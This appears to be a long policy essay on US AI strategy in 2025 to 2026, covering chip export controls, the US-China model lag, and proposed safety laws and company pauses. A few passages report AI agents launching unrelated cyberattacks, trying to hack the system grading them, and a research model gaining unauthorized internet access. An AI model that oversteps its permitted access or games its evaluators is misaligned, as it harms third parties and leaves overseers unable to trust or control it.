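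The administration made the deals because the Gulf had energy and money to spare and the Emiratis promised to finance American data centers at least as large as their own. Officials also worried that Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei, although China had few good AI chips to export in 2025.

Amodei's coalition would admit a monarchy only if it met the coalition's standards, including the one against AI-powered repression. The conditions Washington announced for the Gulf concern chip security. Anthropic also took Gulf money, from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in September 2025, but a minority stake does not put the company's models in Qatar.

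### Agreements and quarrels with allies

Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, comes closer to an alliance. The State Department launched it in December 2025. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026. Aschenbrenner wanted several of the same countries as allies, also because of their place in the chip supply chain. But the declaration is not binding, and it gives its members no vote on how the United States develops or uses AI.

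Signing a supply-chain pact gave Singapore little protection from US export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added license requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers would divert them to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes an exemption for users with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The rule may be a sensible way to prevent diversion, but it treats companies from a country that signed the pact as a security risk.

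Trump also imposed tariffs on most of the allies that either plan would need. Japan and South Korea got lower rates in 2025 after promising to invest $550 billion and $350 billion in the United States. In December 2025 Washington suspended a three-month-old technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, partly over complaints about food standards and a tax on digital services. The investments may well strengthen American industry, but a government that has just had to promise billions of dollars for a lower tariff has less reason to believe that the United States would share superintelligence with it.

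### Two years of chip policy

An American lead over China depends partly on who gets the chips, and the rules on that have changed repeatedly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
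| July 2025 | The administration agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15 percent of revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China |
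| November 19, 2026 | A rule on remote access to chips takes effect |
| December 3, 2026 | Three chip bills win a crucial endorsement in the Senate |

The Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, with controls on the weights of some models. American partners had also objected to it, because many of them were in a lower tier than they thought they deserved, so its repeal was not simply a concession to China. The Commerce Department promised a replacement but took eighteen months to repeal the rule formally.

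The form of payment also changed. The 15 percent share was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the government instead had Nvidia bring the chips from Taiwan through the United States and pay a 25 percent import tariff before sending them to China. On the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, the tariff would come to roughly $600 million. That is a small sum for a federal government, but it gives the government a financial interest in chip sales to China, the rival it is trying to outpace.

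### Selling to keep China dependent

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the administration's argument for selling chips to China. He wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology while the United States kept its best chips back. This is plausible because engineers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing much of that work. Every sale Nvidia makes is also one that Huawei doesn't get, which leaves Huawei with less money and fewer users to help it improve.

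Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a commercial version of the argument in April 2026, saying that it did the country a disservice to "concede that market". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) contrasts this with the view of the China hawks, who wanted to preserve the American lead by depriving Chinese laboratories of computing power. Amodei agrees with the hawks and credits export controls with much of that lead. Their best argument is that a Chinese company can use an H200 to train a better model as soon as it installs the chip, whereas dependence on American chips benefits the United States only later, and only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply before China finds another.

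Beijing seems to have taken the dependence argument seriously. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

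Beijing's response was awkward for both the hawks and the administration. It held back much of the influx of chips that the hawks had feared, but it also refused the dependence that the administration's strategy required. Frequent changes in American policy probably strengthened that refusal, since a buyer that has lost its supply once has good reason to pay for a domestic alternative.

James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance, which may be as many as 100,000 chips, has to stay outside mainland China. Those chips can still help Chinese companies, because an engineer in Beijing can train a model on a computer in Malaysia.

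### The remote-access rule

The November 19 rule covers that kind of rental. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on shipments. Unusually for an agency, BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

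"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10^24 operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 chips would need about four months to repeat that training. They would need about fifty years to repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch's more speculative estimate. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and small models, but not enough to train frontier models. Renting from several data centers would not raise the limit if they worked together as one, because the rule adds up their processing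 performance.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may lose access to additional chips. How much the rule lengthens the lead will depend on how many licenses Commerce grants.

### The bills before Congress

Chip smuggling gave Congress a reason to go further. Huang resigned in November, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. He got his job back eleven days later. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut"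 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Scott had just agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarizes:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
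- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

House and Senate leaders had already accepted the measures to rein in chip sales. Trump would find the defense bill hard to veto because he wants its military spending. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent. That may be too low, since few lawmakers were still blocking them.

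The MATCH Act is also a good test of how the United States treats its allies. It would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so a Dutch company would bear much of the cost, on a timetable set in Washington. Both governments have restricted some of their own exports since 2023, after long negotiations, so agreement is possible without a deadline. Amodei supports the MATCH and Overwatch bills as a good first step and also wants allies to coordinate their controls, but a coalition that starts with an ultimatum is closer to the Action Plan's approach than to his essay's.

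### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers can measure a lead in months by finding the first American model to score as high as a new Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had scored 146.8, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. Epoch's margin of error for the DeepSeek score runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which spans American models released from about January to July 2025, so the true lag could have been anywhere from five to ten months.

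In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, so private tests are better evidence of its ability.

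Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* puts the gap at a couple of weeks and reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up. The article cites a ranking in which K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in June, so matching release dates puts K3 only about a month behind it.

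Mowshowitz was less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, he thought that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that Moonshot had partly "distilled" it, meaning trained it on the outputs of other companies' models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found Kimi K3 well below the best models at cyber tasks, where a lead has military value.

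| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
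| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | About half a month |

The CAISI figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British figure comes from The Decoder, and the figure for open models comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis. Comparisons of open and closed models are only a rough guide to the gap between US and Chinese models, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

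Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, 2026). Converting that lead into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising. On a nearly solved test, for example, a 2.7 percent gain might take a year.

This evidence best supports a lag of four to eight months in mid-2026. That probably understates the gap between the two countries' best models, because American companies withhold some of theirs from general release. Claude Mythos, for instance, was already in restricted use three months before Kimi K3 appeared.

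The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the total performance of the world's known AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Epoch counted machines by location. A cluster in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would have counted as Malaysian, so China's real share was probably somewhat larger.

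### What a chip sale could do to the lead

Suppose a Chinese company is eight months behind and buys more H200s. A rough estimate of the effect needs some assumptions:

- Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, Amodei's guess from January 2025.
- More chips and better methods are interchangeable.
- The company puts its new chips to work immediately, and devotes the same share of them to training as before.
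- American companies progress exactly as they would have without the sale.

Quadrupling the company's computing power is then worth a year of progress, and doubling it is worth six months. In general, multiplying it by *k* is worth 12 × log₄ *k* months.

| H200s bought | New lag, starting from 50,000 equivalent chips | New lag, starting from 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.4 months | 7.6 months |
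| 50,000 | 2 months | 6.1 months |
| 100,000 | None; 1.5 months ahead | 4.5 months |

The top row is roughly what several Chinese companies had received by November 2026, and the bottom row is the reported maximum allowance for each. The results depend heavily on how many chips the company already has, which outsiders seldom know. The example probably exaggerates the effect, because new data centers take time to build and extra chips can't fully replace good ideas. On the other hand, it leaves out that the sale also slows the leader if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to American companies.

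Chip controls work the same way in reverse. To stretch an eight-month lead to two years, the United States would have to deprive the Chinese company of about 84 percent of its computing power, assuming nothing else changed. The remote-access rule might do that to a company that rented nearly all of its computing power abroad, but not to one with its own data centers in China.

### Whether a two-year lead exists

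None of these estimates puts the US lead at the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. The widest gap Epoch recorded after 2023 was 14 months. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that a Chinese model had reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out, so the lead has probably shrunk since he wrote. If it is now about six months, the six-month delay he thought safety might require would use it up.

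Mowshowitz adds that "the months are denser now", because AI improves more in each one. A six-month lead in 2026 may therefore mean a bigger gap in ability than a one-year lead did in 2023. A bigger gap could help the United States win a war, but it doesn't give researchers more time to check whether a system is safe.

Distillation might give the leader a little more time to wait. Aschenbrenner's arithmetic assumes that a rival keeps its pace while the leader waits. But if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, they would have less to copy when American companies stopped releasing new ones, and would probably slow down too. Nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from copying, so a government that relied on this slowdown would be taking a considerable risk with a lead of a few months.

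## Whether anything made progress depend on safety

A lead of four to eight months helps with safety only if somebody uses it to slow down. A safety condition specifies in advance when they must do so. Under American drug law, for example, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration finds from trials that it is safe and effective, however much the company has spent on it.

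Suppose a developer's new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Government-funded safety research might explain why the model has this ability. A voluntary tester could warn the developer, which would decide for itself whether to release the model. Under a reporting law, officials would hear about the problem, perhaps after somebody had made the pathogen. Under a safety condition, the developer could not release the model until it had fixed the problem.

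A fixed delay does not make release depend on safety either. If every model had to wait 60 days, a dangerous model would be released after the same wait as a harmless one.

As of early December 2026, no federal law made training or releasing an AI model depend on a finding about its risks. Developers had imposed a few such conditions on themselves.

### How Amodei came to want binding rules

Aschenbrenner left the decision to slow down to whoever commanded The Project. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. By June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release.

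In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had since persuaded him that testing finished models was not enough. AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, including on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Little harm resulted, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

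In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

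In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation that would let the government block the training and internal use of a frontier model as well as its release. This closes a large gap in Amodei's June proposal, under which a company could have kept a dangerous model off the market while using it to design the next one. He still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he wants a condition that developers can meet.

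### Federal testing without a power to stop

CAISI works with American developers under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies do not have to hold back a model because of what the testers find.

The tests can still make a product safer. In 2025 CAISI's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. The flaws let an attacker take control of a session in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The product was already on the market, and the repair took little work. It is much less clear what a company would do if a flaw took six months to repair and a competitor was two months behind.

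The Trump administration moved slightly further in 2026 with an executive order that Amodei welcomed in June as an incremental step "towards a greater role for government in AI". In the same passage he asked for a power to block dangerous models, which suggests that the order had not created one.

### State laws

States could have supplied the missing requirement that progress depend on safety. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The later laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois are transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

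The White House proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted the proposal. If it did, the immediate loss would be mostly transparency, since these state laws don't require models to pass a test before release. The greater loss would come later, because states might no longer be able to revive a bill like SB 1047.

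Amodei's November essay takes the opposite position. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### The accord and the task force

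The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to a federal statement of what frontier developers should do. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

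1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

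This is a sensible way to run a company that might build something dangerous, and it goes further than the AI Action Plan, which set no such expectations for developers. A conscientious board committee could stop a training run, but the accord doesn't require it to, and a company could release a model and fix the problem afterward.

It also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The executive order Trump signed the same day required federal agencies only to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

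In one clause of the accord, the companies agreed to make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. If it happens again, the accord provides for auditors and board members to hear about it, but it sets no penalty.

The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

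Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so it has political weight. It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in the first half of February 2027. One of its first actions was to tell AI laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

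The new instruction partly restores the reporting duty in Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. That duty covered plans and test results before anything had gone wrong, while the new instruction covers incidents. The administration could punish a company that ignored it, for example by taking away contracts, but the force has no legal power to stop a training run.

### Three bills

Trump's tone softened somewhat in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The accord is compatible with both statements, but a law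 that let officials block a model probably would not be.

Members of Congress had nevertheless put forward three such proposals by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer. All three would let the government stop a dangerous model, but in different ways:

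| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It blocks the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | It withholds the approval a developer needs before release | A developer may still have an unreleased model to use internally |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | It blocks the model, and can also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures take 18 months to start |

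The important difference is that the MONITOR Act keeps an advanced model unreleased until officials approve it, much like a new drug, while the other two allow its release unless officials act. A small agency with too few experts would therefore delay models under the MONITOR Act and miss dangerous ones under the FRONTIER Act.

Timing matters most for the SAFE AI Act because, if Trump signed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect around July 2028, when the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes might already be under way. The draft also has the broadest reach. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could see models unknown to outsiders. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

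### What developers did on their own

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1 and was still in force when OpenAI's president signed the White House accord. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

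That review is a safety condition, and in practice it may be stricter than anything Congress passes. But OpenAI sets the standard, does the review and can change the rules. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started hacking outside systems.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay may continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress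 by January". Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which is another safety condition, though Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough.

Finally, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This is a trial of a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The waiting period is fixed, but an agency could lengthen it.

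Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives their median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
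| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The estimates are highly uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly low. Even so, in the first two rows, a six-week delay has much less effect than a two-week wait, because the delay happens once while the wait applies to each new model. The wait also interrupts the process in which AI helps build better AI.

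### Whether one company can spend a lead

Anthropic's delay is a small trial of Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make time for safety work, carried out by one company without a government order or an agreement with competitors. It can work only if Anthropic has a lead, the delay slows the dangerous part of its work, competitors don't simply take over, and the company uses the time well.

Anthropic probably has a lead. Dave Karpf, a critic of the company, thought in September that it was winning the race. But the lead is small, since Amodei writes that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is a large part of a few months, so Amodei has reason to call the delay "very substantial" if he means the commercial risk.

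The delay does much less to slow dangerous capabilities. If the AI Futures Project is right, a 42-day delay postpones them by two or three days, or about 6 percent of its length. This is probably mainly because Anthropic has postponed a training run without stopping its research. At Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, six weeks of research would raise efficiency by about 17 percent, so the model that starts training in January should be somewhat better than the one that would have started in November.

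Competitors limit the benefit even if a company stops everything. If the leader would build a dangerous system *L* months before the next developer, waiting *D* months delays the world's first such system by *D* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. A company that is two months ahead and waits a year delays it by only two months, because the next developer still builds one on schedule. A company in second place doesn't delay it at all by waiting.

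| Who slows down | Who arrives next | The most that waiting can buy |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Another American company | A few months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | 6 to 12 months by Amodei's figures; 4 to 8 by the estimates for mid-2026 |
| American and Chinese companies | Anyone else with enough chips | As long as the agreement holds |

The best argument for involving a government is that a rule for all American companies would let the country use its whole lead over China, whereas a single company can use only its lead over the next American one. The companies could try to agree among themselves, but Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

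The same arithmetic is a problem for Amodei. He thinks a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the American lead is usually 6 to 12 months, so the lead alone would provide a year at best. To get two, the United States would have to slow China down, which he hopes stricter chip controls will do, or reach an agreement with it. The September plan includes coordination with China, and in November he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents, though this is far less than an agreement to slow down.

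Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. The pause would use up part of the US lead before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed, which is a considerable risk with a lead of a few months.

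Anthropic's use of the time is the most promising part of the trial. The pause delays dangerous systems by an estimated two to three days, but it gives the company six weeks to protect its weights before it creates a more valuable set. If better security stops one theft, the pause will have been worthwhile. Six weeks would help much less with alignment, which researchers have worked on for years without solving.

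Other companies might also copy the delay. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that competitors adopt Anthropic's safety practices when they lose recruits for lacking them. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic sets an example by staying near the front, which makes everyone else develop AI faster too. He also considers the company's best practices "woefully inadequate". So far, OpenAI's endorsement is better evidence that a law is politically possible than that companies will slow down without one.

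A single company can therefore use its lead to make its own next model safer, but it can stop doing so whenever it likes, and it can't give everyone else much extra time. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so more investors now stand to lose from a long delay.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that Anthropic should be setting the pace. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that the company was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that keeps every company in the same order is attractive to the one in front, which gives outsiders a reason to want public control over the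 pace, whatever they think of Amodei's sincerity.

### Whether safety conditions could backfire

Many people in the administration and the industry think binding conditions would make the world less safe. If rules slow the most careful developers, less careful ones catch up, and the first very powerful system might then come from a company or government that tests nothing. The leader would also be less able to defend others, since the best models help find software flaws before attackers do.

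This objection is stronger the more a rule slows the leader. If Anthropic's delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it can't have given China more than a few days. A 60- to 90-day wait for every model is more serious. If it delayed the most capable systems by 3.5 to 5 months, it could use up most of an American lead of four to eight months, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. A real safety condition falls somewhere in between, because a developer whose model passes hardly has to wait. The delay is longest when a model fails, which is also when the country has the most reason to accept it.

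A second objection is that regulators don't know enough to write good rules, which is why Amodei held back until 2026. Lifland supports letting the government block models but doubts that anyone can yet measure the danger well, so he expects endless disputes over individual decisions. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Officials could enforce such a limit without first proving a particular model dangerous, but it would slow safe work as well as dangerous work.

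Officials could also use the power to block a model for political ends. In 2026 the government tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business after a contract dispute. An official with authority over training runs could do more damage, and a company might agree to drop its limits on surveillance to get its next model approved. Amodei would confine the power to specific risks and require a defined administrative process, with protections against favoritism. The MONITOR Act would need such protections most, because an official could punish a developer simply by not acting on its application.

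## Four readings of how the agenda relates to the plans

It is hard to tell whether officials took anything from the two essays, partly because the essays drew on ideas that many people shared. In a note at the front of his essay, Aschenbrenner says it is based on public information, his own ideas, "general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". An official who talked to the same people in San Francisco could have reached similar policies without reading the essay.

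### Whether officials used the essays

The best witness is Dean Ball, who spent four months at the White House in 2025 and wrote most of the AI Action Plan. In June 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that one item in the plan sounds like a "Leopold Aschenbrenner idea". He meant the recommendation to give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in an emergency. He described this as the military commandeering every data center in the country. The plan's wording is much milder, and Ball thinks few people noticed the item because the wording was so dull. He does not say that the item came from Aschenbrenner's essay.

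Other people close to the administration knew the essay. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it, and Aschenbrenner has private discussions with policymakers, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). In its submission to the government on the Action Plan, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Ball joined after leaving the White House, proposed a "Situational Awareness" room to monitor frontier AI around the clock. The phrase is also ordinary military jargon, so its use alone is weak evidence of a link to the essay.

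There is less evidence for Amodei's essay. "Machines of Loving Grace" is listed among the works mentioned in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, but Buchanan advised Biden. The Trump administration did know one of Amodei's later essays, since it put "The Adolescence of Technology" in the record of its case against Anthropic.

Ball's account of the drafting, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, suggests that the plan did not draw on the essays. He did most of his research before joining the White House and describes the plan as a mixture of many people's ideas. The public sent more than 10,000 comments. He sums up the president's objective as "Achieve American AI dominance" and mentions neither essay.

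David Sacks, who signed the plan's introduction, rejected much of the thinking behind Aschenbrenner's essay. In an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind. Sacks saw the leading models performing at similar levels and overtaking one another with each release. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful".

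In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. Amodei denied the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The quarrel is weak evidence about influence, because it came three months after the plan and officials can borrow ideas from people they dislike. Sacks's view of take-off is better evidence, because Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, and an official who did not expect one had little reason to adopt it.

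So people around the Action Plan knew Aschenbrenner's work, but it is doubtful that any measure came from either essay. Most of the readings below don't depend on the essays having influenced policy, since they concern what the policy had in common with the plans.

### An early form of the plans

On the most flattering reading, the government has started to do what the two authors wanted:

1. Aschenbrenner's forecast allowed for a project that was private in name.
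2. By 2026 the government had working ties with the leading developers and shares in chipmakers, and it had begun to restrict who could use frontier models.
3. These measures lead toward government direction of frontier development.
4. Government direction would serve the purposes for which the authors wanted a lead.
5. The agenda therefore realized the plans in an early form.

No prominent writer defends this argument in full. Control Plane's newsletter *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) comes closest, saying that Aschenbrenner was somewhat prescient and that governments will inevitably try to control AI.

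The best evidence comes from the first half of 2026. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball says the government imposed export controls on frontier models, covering all foreigners, with about 90 minutes' notice. Users, including Ball, lost access to Anthropic's Fable model. An executive order on cybersecurity also created a voluntary program to test models in the 30 days before release. Intelligence agencies, chiefly the National Security Agency, run the program, and most of its details are secret. Ball fears that this could end with the government monopolizing frontier AI.

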